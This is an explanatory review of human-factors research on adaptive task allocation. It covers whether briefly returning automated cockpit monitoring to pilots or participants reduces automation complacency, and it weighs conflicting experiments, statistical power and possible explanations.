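# Adaptive task allocation: periodically returning automated tasks to manual control

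## What is adaptive task allocation, and what is it meant to fix?

Adaptive task allocation divides work between a person and a machine and lets tasks move between them during the work, according to a rule built into the system. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, usually call it adaptive automation. They developed it mainly for aircraft cockpits, where autopilots and flight computers had taken over much of what pilots used to do. One use is to help people supervise automation that nearly always works well. People who do this while busy with something else tend to miss the automation's failures. One proposed remedy is to return the task to them from time to time for a limited manual period, during which they do it by hand before the machine resumes.

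A pilot may have to fly the aircraft, balance the fuel between tanks and watch the engine gauges for readings that go out of range. Software can watch the gauges. Under static allocation, the designers decide this once, and the software monitors the gauges from take-off to landing. Under adaptive allocation, the software monitors them most of the time, but a rule returns the task to the pilot, perhaps for ten minutes in every hour or whenever the pilot has had little to do. Under adaptable automation, the task can also move back and forth, but the pilot makes the switch by pressing a button.

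Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a progress report on US Navy research, names two features that distinguish adaptive from static automation. Adaptive automation can turn itself on or off, with or without the operator's explicit consent, and it can change what the operator's task consists of. The Navy researchers therefore distinguished three things a system might do with a task: hand over all of it, hand over part of it, or leave it with the pilot but change its demands, for instance by replacing a hand control with a voice command. Periodically returning an automated task to manual control is an example of the first, since the operator gets the whole task back. The event or measurement that causes the change is called the trigger.

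### Complacency

Aviation safety staff used the word "complacency" before anyone had measured it. In the 1970s, NASA's incident reporting system had it as a coding category, meaning a self-satisfied lack of vigilance based on an unjustified belief that all is well. Experimenters need a behaviour they can count rather than an attitude, so it is more useful to define complacency as checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, and therefore missing its failures. The definition refers to reliability because a pilot who seldom checks a nearly perfect device may be using their attention sensibly.

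Other work makes the problem much worse because each look at an automated gauge takes the pilot's attention from something he still has to do by hand, and most such looks reveal nothing wrong. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes an argument by McDaniel (1988) about fighter aircraft. A pilot who watches the automation continuously can step in about one second after it fails, but a pilot attending to another task needs several seconds to refresh his picture of the situation, notice and identify the failure, and decide what to do. In many situations the aircraft would not survive the delay. McDaniel concluded that a careful pilot would not dare take up a second task, in which case the automation has freed no attention. A pilot who does take one up benefits from the automation but risks responding too late if it fails.

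### The constant and variable reliability experiment

Most experiments on adaptive task allocation use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit work that Comstock and Arnegard released through NASA's Langley Research Center in 1990. Three tasks run at once in separate windows of one screen. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the monitoring task, they watch four moving gauges for abnormal readings. In the fuel management task, they keep two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops working for a minute. Experimenters can automate any of the three tasks and leave the others to the participant.

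*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) used the battery to test an idea about where complacency comes from. The psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a mindset about a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form hardens that mindset. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encourage this. If she was right, people should become complacent about automation that always behaves the same way, even when it is far from perfect, and should keep an open mind about automation whose quality changes.

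The researchers recruited 24 adults aged 19 to 43 and gave them ten minutes of manual practice on all three tasks. Each participant then completed twelve 10-minute blocks, in four sessions of three. Tracking and fuel management stayed manual throughout, while software handled the gauges. In every block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments, each shifting a pointer away from its normal centre. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the right key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began. The researchers told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch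 what it missed.

Automation reliability, the share of malfunctions that the software caught, differed between participants. In one group it was constant: the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of the members and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the second group, reliability alternated between these two values from one block to the next. For the last two blocks, the experimenters shut the automation off for everyone to imitate a total failure, so participants had to catch all the malfunctions themselves.

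The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The constant-reliability group improved when the automation stopped altogether, but it never reached the other group's level. The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which covers 40 participants over two experiments, reports that the groups diverged at about 20 minutes.

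The results rule out several simple explanations for the variable group's greater accuracy. Response times were alike, so the group was not more accurate because it responded more slowly. Tracking and fuel management showed no significant difference, so it did not neglect the other work. The variable and constant groups had also detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they monitored by hand. Having more failures to practise on does not explain the advantage either. Over the ten blocks with automation running, people with constant low reliability had 70 failures to catch, the variable group had 45, and people with constant high reliability had 20. The constant low group performed no better than the constant high group.

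That last comparison surprised the experimenters. It deserves caution because it splits one group of a 24-person study in half, and a study that small could easily miss a real difference between 87.5% and 56.25%.

Complacency can stay hidden for a long time because the software catches most of the malfunctions. If the software catches a share r of them and the person catches a share d of those left over, their combined share is r + (1 − r)d. Suppose an alert person catches 80% of the leftovers and a complacent one 40%. With software that catches 87.5%, the totals are 97.5% and 92.5%, a difference few people would notice in daily use. With the software off, they are 80% and 40%. In the experiment too, the variable group's lead in combined performance was largest after the total failure. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred that complacency could do damage in an emergency even with automation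 that is 99% reliable or better. They did not test automation that good, and their results may not apply to a monitor who sees one failure a month rather than at least two every ten minutes.

In the 1993 version, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the misses came from the combination of constant reliability and competing tasks. The experimenters recorded how many failures people caught and how fast, so less frequent checking is an inference from the misses, though a natural one.

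This result suggests using manual periods. If unchanging automation makes people less alert, then changing it should keep them alert. Varying its reliability would be an odd choice in an aircraft, because the software would have to be made worse on purpose for part of the flight. Giving the gauges back to the pilot for a while also provides a change, without making the software worse. But participants got the gauges back only at the very end, after the software had stopped for good, so the experiment couldn't show how a manual period affects monitoring once the software resumes. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy studied that question in an experiment published in 1996.

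### Where the idea came from

The older approach to dividing work between people and machines was to list what each does well and assign each task once. Paul Fitts drew up the best-known such list in 1951. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history written by several of the field's founders, Parasuraman traces the alternative, an allocation that changes with circumstances, to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Hancock credits William Rouse with the first systematic treatment of it in human–machine systems.

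Rouse's NASA-funded group at the University of Illinois modelled the cockpit as a queue in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976). Malfunctions and steering demands arrive at random, and two servers deal with them, a pilot and a computer, both imperfect and imperfectly informed about each other. The problem is then when to switch the computer on. Queueing theorists had already solved a simple case, with one server and a penalty for starting and stopping it: switch the server on when the queue grows past some length M, and off only when it has shrunk to a shorter length m, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. The group based its case for varying the computer's role on simulation analyses. For its experiments with people, it had so far planned an unaided condition and a static aid, which followed the same policy in every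 situation.

*Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (Chu and Rouse, 1979) turned this into a design proposal. The computer would be a backup decision maker, taking over when the person's workload became excessive and stopping when it became acceptable again. Rouse, who called the concept adaptive aiding, later recalled that when his group first described it to pilots, in 1974 and 1975, the pilots' comments ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive, though still conservative.

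The Navy then funded the experiments that the idea had lacked. The naval air research centre at Warminster, Pennsylvania, ran the programme, called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, with university groups at Catholic University in Washington and at Minnesota. Hancock and colleagues date its start to 1980, but that looks like an error, since Morrison's 1993 report describes work from its third and fourth years. NASA Langley supplied the task battery and shared the cost of the experiment on constant and variable reliability. In a theory report drafted in 1990, Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that design advice still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis. Three years later Morrison offered 13 provisional guidelines based on experiments, nearly all of them laboratory studies using versions of the battery.

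### Three things a manual period might restore

Advocates have hoped for three distinct benefits from returning a task to manual control. The first is better attention to the automation's failures. In the cockpit example, after ten minutes of monitoring the gauges himself, the pilot might catch more of the software's misses once it takes over again, an effect called adaptive recovery. The second is unaided skill, the ability to do the job without automation, which people may lose through disuse (deskilling). The manual period might help the pilot read gauges competently a year from now. The third is situation awareness, knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. During the ten minutes, the pilot might learn that the left engine is running hot today.

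People can stop paying attention to an automated task without losing the skill to do it by hand. In the reliability experiment, people who could detect malfunctions well by hand missed them when software did the job. Parasuraman and colleagues report that pilots of highly automated aircraft often fly by hand for fear of losing basic flying skills. A pilot could keep those skills that way and still neglect the autopilot whenever it is on.

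The benefits appear over different periods and need different tests. Adaptive recovery can be measured within minutes by counting the failures caught, whereas deskilling may take months or years. One of the Navy's guidelines is, in effect, that short cycles of automation do not harm manual skill, based on tests of people returning to a task after a 10-minute automated block. This is a fair way to test the effect of a brief absence, but it provides very little evidence about a pilot who has hardly touched the controls for a year.

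Measuring situation awareness requires asking operators about the state of the system, and their answers don't necessarily match their performance. In three experiments by Kibbe and Wilson (1989), reviewed by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants worked with a simulated electronic-warfare display and then reported what they remembered of it. Their recall did not differ significantly between manual and automated versions of the task. According to one of the guidelines in Morrison, automating a complex, changing task such as fuel management gives the largest gains on simpler tasks done alongside it, but also the greatest loss of overall awareness.

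So evidence that manual periods improve failure detection doesn't show that they preserve skill or awareness, or vice versa. Researchers have tended to cite separate work for each. Hancock and colleagues cite the 1996 experiment on complacency and a 2006 study on awareness. In *Dynamic Decision Aiding*, Hilburn lists better monitoring and the retention of manual skill as two possible benefits, and notes that the preliminary evidence for them came mostly from control and monitoring tasks.

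### Two directions

Adaptive allocation can also move work in either direction. Chu and Rouse envisioned the machine taking over work when a person has too much of it. A manual period instead gives work to a person who has lost familiarity with a task. Parasuraman and colleagues combined the two in a single goal of keeping the pilot's workload near a level "neither too low nor too high". They thought boredom was mainly a problem for airline and long-haul military transport crews, while fighter pilots were usually overloaded.

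Evidence that a computer helps by taking over tasks at busy moments does not show that returning tasks helps at quiet ones, because taking over tasks reduces a person's workload and returning them increases it. Complacency also doesn't come only from having too little to do. The participants who missed the most failures were steering and managing fuel the whole time, and the misses disappeared when they had only the gauges to monitor. A system that returned tasks only to people with spare time might never have given the gauges back to them.

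## Does a period of manual control restore failure detection?

Early experiments found that a period of manual control does restore failure detection. After ten minutes of monitoring the gauges themselves, people caught about twice as many of the software's misses as people who had left the gauges to the software throughout. Two later experiments with the same kind of task battery found no such gain. Mustapha Mouloua, one of the three researchers behind the best-known early experiment, worked on both, so the conflicting results did not come from rival research groups.

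### The 1996 experiment

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, automated only the gauges, as in the reliability experiment. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions, each divided into ten-minute blocks.

All participants worked under the same conditions for the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes while also steering and managing fuel, and then the software took over the gauges again for the rest of the experiment. In a second group, participants got the same manual period only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen below a set standard. The control group never returned to manual monitoring.

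The researchers called the first rule model-based because it relies on a prediction that anyone's monitoring will have become poor by that time. They called the second rule performance-based because, unlike the first, it takes account of how the particular person is doing. Both groups detected significantly more automation failures than the controls in the blocks after the manual period, although all the participants had done badly in the first 40 minutes.

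The team had described the same design three years earlier in two papers that Morrison collected, which report the size of the effect. The 18 participants were not pilots. During the first four blocks, all three groups caught about 35% of the failures. The standard for the performance-based group was 57%. In the sixth block, the first after the manual period, the two adaptive groups caught an average of 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the control group.

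That is a large gain, but not a full restoration. In the team's earlier work with unchanging automation, participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored manually, but only about 32% of those the software missed when it was running. If the new participants were similar, the manual period restored somewhat more than half of the detection performance they had lost under automation. Some of this gain soon disappeared as the gap between the adaptive groups and the controls narrowed over the remaining blocks. The researchers took this as a sign that the original decline was repeating.

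One of the two early papers has four sessions, and the other has three, like the 1996 article. One also puts the "overall benefit" at about 62% for both rules, which could mean that participants caught 62% of the failures after the manual period or that their detection rate rose by 62%, from about 35% to about 57%. The second reading fits better with the 60% rate in the first block and the decline after it. The 1996 article may cover some of the same people as the early papers, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations.

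The experiment was a weak test of whether one rule is better than the other. The groups averaged 35% before the manual period, well below the 57% standard, so most members of the performance-based group must have failed it and received the same ten minutes of manual control as everyone in the model-based group. Similar results would be expected from such similar treatment. The model-based group also provides cleaner evidence that manual periods work, because everyone in it had one. In the performance-based group, anyone who was already monitoring well kept the software on, and their good scores raised the group's later average even though they had no manual period.

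### Pilots and repeated manual periods

Undergraduates and other novices might neglect the gauges because the cockpit is unfamiliar to them. The researchers therefore tested experienced pilots too, first with static automation. They compared 8 pilots with 12 non-pilots. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions under manual control and about 55% of failures under automation. They did better than the non-pilots throughout but showed the same kind of decline.

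In a further comparison, some pilots monitored manually for ten minutes in the fifth block while others used the software throughout. The two groups performed alike beforehand, but afterwards the pilots who had monitored manually did significantly better. This is probably the most encouraging early result for real cockpits, since it suggests that experts benefit too. But the pilots had less to regain, because their performance had fallen only 15 points, from 70% to 55%, compared with more than 40 points for the non-pilots.

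Because the gain faded, the researchers asked whether a second manual period would renew it. Non-pilots handled the gauges manually in the fifth and eighth blocks, with 20 minutes of automation in between, while the control group had no manual periods. Detection improved after the manual periods and was significantly better over the later automated blocks than before the first manual period. The researchers suggested that repeating manual periods might prevent poor monitoring "for an indefinite period of time".

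Two manual periods half an hour apart can't support a claim that broad. The reported comparison is between the same people before and after, and the control group had no manual period. The experiment would have needed a group with only one manual period to show that the second added something. The result does make it less likely that the effect is a one-time response to the surprise of first getting a task back.

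Another experiment in Morrison tested three adaptive groups over nine blocks and let one group refuse the manual period. Preliminary results again suggested a benefit that lasted several blocks, with no clear difference between the groups. But there was no control group with static automation throughout, and two of the three groups got the manual period because of low scores. People selected for low scores tend to improve somewhat even without intervention, so this experiment adds little evidence that manual control helps.

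### Two experiments without adaptive recovery

The first of the later experiments was Jones's (2007) doctoral dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, which Mouloua supervised. It aimed to extend the 1996 experiment and several others, in part by testing whether a much shorter manual period of five minutes would be enough if it was repeated regularly. If so, operators could keep their attention on the automation with little extra work.

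Jones tested 54 undergraduates on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in four 25-minute sessions. Half had repeated five-minute manual periods separated by about 20 minutes of automation, and the other half had none. Within each half, the software was 30% reliable for nine people, 60% reliable for nine and 90% reliable for nine.

During the manual periods, participants caught significantly more malfunctions and responded faster. The advantage disappeared once the software resumed, and Jones reported no adaptive recovery. The improvement during the manual periods was expected, because people in the earlier studies had also monitored far better by hand, but it shows that the participants had room to improve. If they had already been catching nearly everything under automation, a manual period could not have helped them much, and the absence of recovery would mean very little.

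Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, were mainly interested in the test equipment. They wanted to know whether people monitored equally well on MATB-II, a new version of the battery. They also compared the cathode-ray monitors of the 1990s with modern flat screens, to allow a fairer comparison with older studies. They randomly assigned 60 participants to five groups. Four groups covered the combinations of battery version and screen, and all four went back to monitoring the gauges manually at the midpoint. The fifth used the original battery on a cathode-ray screen and had no manual period.

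Monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the battery, but the manual period made no significant difference. One of the four adaptive groups allows a close replication of the early work, since it used the old software on the old type of screen and differed from the controls only in having a manual period. The other three groups are harder to interpret, because any difference between them and the controls could come from the equipment.

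### A flight simulator study

A more recent experiment had a favourable result, but it measured how well pilots controlled an aircraft after a failure, not whether they detected one. Lyu, Li and Lee (2023), in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots’ Flight Control Performance*, had 26 student pilots fly between Hong Kong and Guangzhou twice in a simulator of a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aeroplane. On one flight, the autopilot flew throughout. On the other, it handed control to the pilot for two minutes at 10 minutes and again at 30 minutes. Half the pilots flew the uninterrupted version first. After 42 minutes of each flight, the engine stopped, and the pilot had to keep the aircraft level and steady until it landed.

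Pilots kept the aircraft steadier during the descent if they had flown by hand earlier in the flight. Their average roll (sideways tilt) was 6.4 degrees, against 9.2 after uninterrupted autopilot, and the pitch and roll angles fluctuated about half as much. Average pitch did not differ significantly. The other three measures favoured the manual periods, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.041, but this evidence is modest given that four measures were tested. None of the differences would remain significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0125.

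Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that the pilots became better at noticing failures. An engine stopping in flight is hard to miss, and the autopilot had not made an error for them to catch. The experiment came closer to measuring return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task by hand just after the automation stops. The pilots with manual periods had practised steering the same simulator ten minutes earlier, which could have been enough to help. And on the second flight, the engine failure could not have surprised anyone very much.

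The eye-tracking data bear more directly on complacency. Lyu and colleagues recorded where pilots looked during the cruise, leaving out the minutes of manual flying and the matching minutes of the other flight. While the autopilot was flying, the 21 pilots with usable recordings glanced at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, an average of 139 times on the flight with manual periods and 61 times on the flight without. They also looked at the altimeter more often on the flight with manual periods (73 glances versus 34) and out of the window less often (860 versus 1,020). If complacency means checking too seldom, this is the most direct evidence here that manual periods reduce it. However, a pilot who has already had to take over once may be watching the instruments in case it happens again, and such watchfulness might not carry over to a fault that gives no warning.

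| Study | Participants | Manual periods | Detection of failures once the software resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues (1996), with early figures from Morrison | 18 non-pilots in the early account | 10 minutes, once | Better than controls; about 60% against 30% in the next block, then a narrowing gap |
| Morrison, pilot experiment | Experienced pilots | 10 minutes, once | Better than controls |
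| Morrison, repeated periods | Non-pilots | 10 minutes, twice | Better than before the first manual period |
| Morrison, three adaptive groups | No control group | 10 minutes, once | Preliminary sign of a gain over several blocks |
| Jones | 54 students, 27 with manual periods | 5 minutes, repeatedly | No adaptive recovery |
| Stader and colleagues | 60 people in five groups | Once, at the midpoint | No significant effect |
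| Lyu and colleagues | 26 student pilots, each flying both ways | 2 minutes, twice | No data on detection; steadier flying after an engine failure |

### Could small samples explain the disagreement?

All of these experiments were small, so the negative ones might have missed a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups at the conventional 5% significance level, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

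2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and the standard deviation describes how much people within a group differ from each other. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed to put 80% of possible results beyond that cut-off. Small groups need slightly more than the formula gives, because the standard deviation itself has to be estimated from a few people.

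With 27 people per group, as Jones had overall, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.8 standard deviations. With 9 per group, as Jones had at each level of reliability, it is about 1.4. If Stader and colleagues divided their 60 participants equally, each group had 12, and the smallest difference that the closest replication of the early work could detect was about 1.2. Pooling all four groups that had a manual period lowers this to about 0.9 but mixes in the differences between the displays.

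What those figures mean in percentage points depends on how much detection rates vary between people. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 points, which makes the early gap of 30 points equal to one standard deviation. Jones, with her full sample, would have had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The close replication by Stader and colleagues would have had about a 65% chance. The probability that both would miss such an effect is about 2%. If people vary less than this, both studies were more sensitive and that probability is lower. Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the conflicting results if the original effect size was right and the later conditions were comparable.

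The results could be compatible if the real effect is smaller. If it were half as large, 15 points, Jones would have had about a 44% chance of detecting it and Stader and colleagues about 21%. Both would miss it nearly half the time, so two null results would not be surprising.

The early figure may have been too high. If the 18 non-pilots formed three equal groups, the study compared 12 adaptive participants with 6 controls. With groups that small, a difference is significant only if it is at least 1.06 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would therefore reach significance only if chance more than doubled it. For this reason, small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

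But the early team would have needed that kind of luck more than once, because it also found a significant benefit in pilots. With a true gap of 0.5, the chance of a significant result in a 12-against-6 comparison is only about 15%. This calculation treats each study as a simple comparison of group averages after the manual period. Comparing each person's scores before and after can often detect smaller effects, which makes the early successes less improbable but the later failures harder to attribute to chance. A moderate effect that was weaker in the later conditions fits the results better than a uniformly large effect or none.

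### Reliability, shorter periods and other displays

One difference between the experiments is the range of software reliability in Jones, which included three levels. Software that is 30% reliable misses seven malfunctions in ten, so people have little reason to rely on it, and a manual period can do little to reduce complacency. If manual periods helped only users of the more dependable software, averaging over all three levels would dilute the benefit. An effect of one standard deviation that existed only at 90% reliability would shrink to a third of that in the average, and an analysis of the full sample would probably not detect it. An analysis of only the 18 people at the 90% level would have had about an even chance of detecting the full effect.

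The 90% condition also provides the fewest failures to count. At the reliability experiment's malfunction rate, 32 malfunctions would occur in 20 minutes of automation. Software that is 90% reliable would leave about three of them for the participant to detect, so the participant's score could only be none, a third, two thirds or all. Software that is 30% reliable would leave about 22. The condition most like dependable real-world automation therefore gives the least precise measure of how well a person monitors it, unless the experimenter runs many more people or much longer sessions.

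Testing whether recovery depends on reliability is even harder. With nine people per cell, the benefits at two reliability levels would have to differ by about 1.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But dilution can't be the whole explanation. In the reliability experiment, people were at least as complacent with the less reliable of the two constant-reliability systems. If that holds in general, the 60% and 90% conditions should both have produced complacency that a manual period could reduce, and two thirds of the participants in Jones were in one of those conditions.

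Halving the manual period may have mattered more. The early experiment with two manual periods and Jones both left about 20 minutes of automation between manual periods, but those periods lasted ten minutes in the early experiment and five in Jones. Five minutes may be too short to restore failure detection. Lyu and colleagues found changed gaze patterns after two-minute periods, which is evidence against a simple minimum length, although looking at an instrument more often is easier than catching its faults. None of these experiments compared five minutes with ten while keeping everything else the same, so length remains only a plausible explanation.

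The display is a less convincing explanation for the null result. Stader and colleagues showed that the battery version affects how well people monitor, so there is good reason not to compare detection percentages across studies that used different versions. If they had used only the new battery, that effect would also explain their null result. But they also tested the old battery on the old kind of screen, with and without a manual period, and the manual period still made no significant difference overall. The small size of the groups is therefore a better defence of the original finding.

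### How the finding has been received

Other researchers treated adaptive recovery as established fairly quickly. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of how people behave around automation and includes the effect of intermittently returning control to the operator among the "benchmark findings" the model had to explain. A model that reproduces the effect may help to explain it, but it adds no evidence that the effect occurs.

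O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They reviewed the published literature, consulted automation experts and visited a company designing nuclear plants with adaptive systems. They concluded that adaptive automation helps operators recognise automation failures and deal with them, but noted that the research is limited. Their conclusion also covers systems that relieve an overloaded operator, so it is only partly about manual periods.

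Settling the matter would take a larger experiment than any of these. If the true gain is 15 percentage points and people vary with a standard deviation of 30, researchers would need about 128 people, half with a manual period and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more people for a single comparison than Jones and Stader and colleagues tested in total. The study would have to keep the ten-minute manual period and constant reliability of the early work, include enough automation failures to give each person a meaningful score, and follow people for at least 40 minutes after the manual period, because the gain in the early experiments was already shrinking by then.

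## Why might a manual period improve later monitoring?

If a manual period does improve later monitoring, what it has to include depends on why. During ten minutes of monitoring the gauges by hand, the pilot practises spotting malfunctions, has many more of them to respond to, learns that the software does not always run, and gets a change of activity. If only one of these matters, a designer might be able to provide it without giving the pilot a whole extra task.

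### Four explanations

One explanation is that people forget what a malfunction looks like while software handles them, and a manual period reminds them. This is not very convincing for the gauges, where a malfunction is just a pointer away from its normal centre. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues) reviews experiments that varied how long people practised by hand before the software took over. Sixty minutes of manual training did not reduce complacency compared with 30 minutes. If people missed faults because their memory of them had faded, the extra practice should have helped.

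Relearning may matter more for tasks that are harder to follow. The Navy researchers distinguished stable tasks such as gauge monitoring, where a signal always means the same thing, from dynamic ones such as fuel management, where turning on a pump can be right at one moment and wrong the next. Someone who hasn't managed the fuel for 40 minutes may have lost track of it, and a manual period would bring them up to date. According to Morrison's summary, manual periods improved supervision of all three tasks in the battery and seemed to help more with dynamic tasks. The summary gives no figures, so this is weak evidence.

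Another explanation is that the manual period changes how often people expect to have to act. In the reliability experiment, each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. A person monitoring by hand had to respond to all 16, while a person backing up software that was 87.5% reliable had to respond to two. Singh and colleagues also give 87.5% as the reliability in the 1993 version of the 1996 experiment, so the same contrast very probably applies there.

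Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people detect faint or rare signals, can be used to estimate how much expectation could matter. It assumes that a person responds when the impression of a fault passes some threshold. Suppose faulty and normal gauges produce impressions that differ by two standard deviations on average. If faults needing a response become eight times as frequent, an ideal observer lowers the threshold by ln(8)/2, or about 1.04 standard deviations. Someone who had been catching 35% of the faults would then catch about 74%, and their false alarms would rise from about 1% of normal readings to about 9%. That gain in detection is nearly as large as the gap between manual and automated monitoring in the early experiments, so expectation alone could in principle account for most of that gap. However, people usually adjust their thresholds by less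 than the ideal amount, and the two-standard-deviation separation is only an assumption.

This also suggests that false alarms can help tell expectation from relearning. Someone who has become better at recognising faults should catch more of them without raising more false alarms, while someone who merely expects more faults should raise more false alarms too. Reports of the early manual-period experiments concentrate on the share of failures caught, which can't distinguish the two.

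People might also overestimate the software's reliability, with the manual period correcting the estimate. It is easy to see how the overestimate would arise. In the reliability experiment, people saw a red light for every malfunction that the software caught, but got no sign of those that both they and the software missed. If software catches a share r of malfunctions and the person notices a share d of the rest, its apparent reliability is

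r / (r + (1 − r)d)

If the software catches 87.5% of malfunctions and people notice 35% of the ones it misses, it seems to them to be 95% reliable. At the same detection rate, software that catches only 56.25% seems to be 79% reliable, which may help explain why people were as complacent about it as about the better software. The overestimate also reinforces itself, because people who trust the software check it less and so see fewer of its failures.

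But a manual period does not obviously correct the estimate, because nobody can see the software fail while it is off. A person who catches 75% of 16 malfunctions by hand finds 12. In a block with the software on, the same person would have seen 14 red lights and noticed perhaps one malfunction that the software missed. Someone comparing these counts would have no reason to think that the software had been missing faults, and might even conclude that it was the better monitor. The manual period could still reduce trust if people take the handover as a warning. In the 1993 version, a tone and an on-screen message announced each change 30 seconds ahead, and a participant might well have wondered why the task was returning to manual control.

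Finally, the evidence is mostly against the idea that a manual period helps simply because a change of activity relieves monotony. The control group in the early experiment also had breaks between sessions, yet its monitoring did not improve. People monitored well when the gauges were their only task, which is surely duller than doing three tasks at once. The participants in Jones changed activity repeatedly without any lasting gain.

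### Learning not to respond

Farrell and Lewandowsky tried to explain these findings psychologically in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by connections that strengthen or weaken with experience. Such a network can become complacent by learning not to respond. While the software handles the gauges, the network repeatedly sees a gauge without having to act, which strengthens the connection between seeing a gauge and not responding. When the network has to respond by hand, the same learning process strengthens the connection between a faulty gauge and the key press, and some of this learning remains when the software takes over again. On this view, people can become complacent out of habit, without forming an opinion about the software.

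Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model could account for four results: the basic complacency effect, better monitoring of software whose reliability varies, the effect of task complexity, and the effect of intermittently returning control to the operator. Explaining all four with one mechanism is a real achievement, since each is easy to explain separately. But this fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the experiments were published before the model was built to explain them.

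A much simpler learning rule illustrates what such a model has to account for. In this rule, q is a person's expectation that a malfunction will need a response. After each malfunction, q moves 5% of the distance towards the outcome (1 if a response was needed, 0 if not). After a long period with 87.5% reliable software, q settles around 12.5%. Ten minutes of manual monitoring, with 16 malfunctions, raise it to about 61%. Five minutes raise it only to about 42%, so the rule implies a smaller effect for the short manual periods in Jones. Once the software resumes, q falls to about 34% in ten minutes and to about 14% in forty.

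This rule makes expectation depend only on how often people have to respond, which conflicts with the evidence. People using software with a constant reliability of 56.25% had to respond to 7 of every 16 malfunctions, while the variable-reliability group averaged 4.5. The rule therefore predicts better monitoring from the constant group, but the variable group did far better. A model that reproduces this result, as Farrell and Lewandowsky's does, must do more than keep a running average. It might, for instance, learn faster when conditions change.

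The second conflict concerns the order of events. In the reliability experiment, people practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes before the software took over. The 1996 experiment had a similar design, so its participants probably also went straight from manual work to automation. Yet they monitored poorly for the first 40 minutes and much better for the 40 minutes after the later manual period. If ten minutes of manual monitoring were enough to improve later monitoring, the initial practice should have helped too.

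General practice can't explain the difference, because the controls had just as much and did not improve. The later manual period differed by interrupting the automation. People could compare doing the task with supervising it, and they learned that the software's role could change without their asking. This explanation fits the idea behind the reliability experiment, that people stop examining a device that always behaves the same way. It fits less well with Jones, where the arrangement changed more often and nobody recovered. The initial practice may also have been less effective because people were still learning the tasks.

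### Failures without a manual period

The variable-reliability experiment had already shown that people can monitor software well without ever taking over from it. Other research tested whether experiencing an aid's failures in training has a similar effect. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises one such experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), and a related one.

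Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that ran by itself. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's own readings before accepting it. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and 75% did in the related experiment. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it. People who had never experienced the aid failing, for example during training, tended more strongly to rely on it without proper checking.

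The version of the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used provides more direct evidence about complacency than the cockpit experiments do. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. Confirming most diagnoses takes two to four readings, so the experimenters can compare the checks a person made with the checks needed. In the cockpit experiments, they had to infer how well participants were checking from what they missed.

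In two experiments, Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure of the aid affects people more strongly than a period in which it works well. If people become more watchful because they trust the automation less, then a single visible failure might improve monitoring as much as ten minutes of manual work, while adding much less workload. The operator would keep the automation, and the designer would only have to arrange some failures, such as errors planted as tests.

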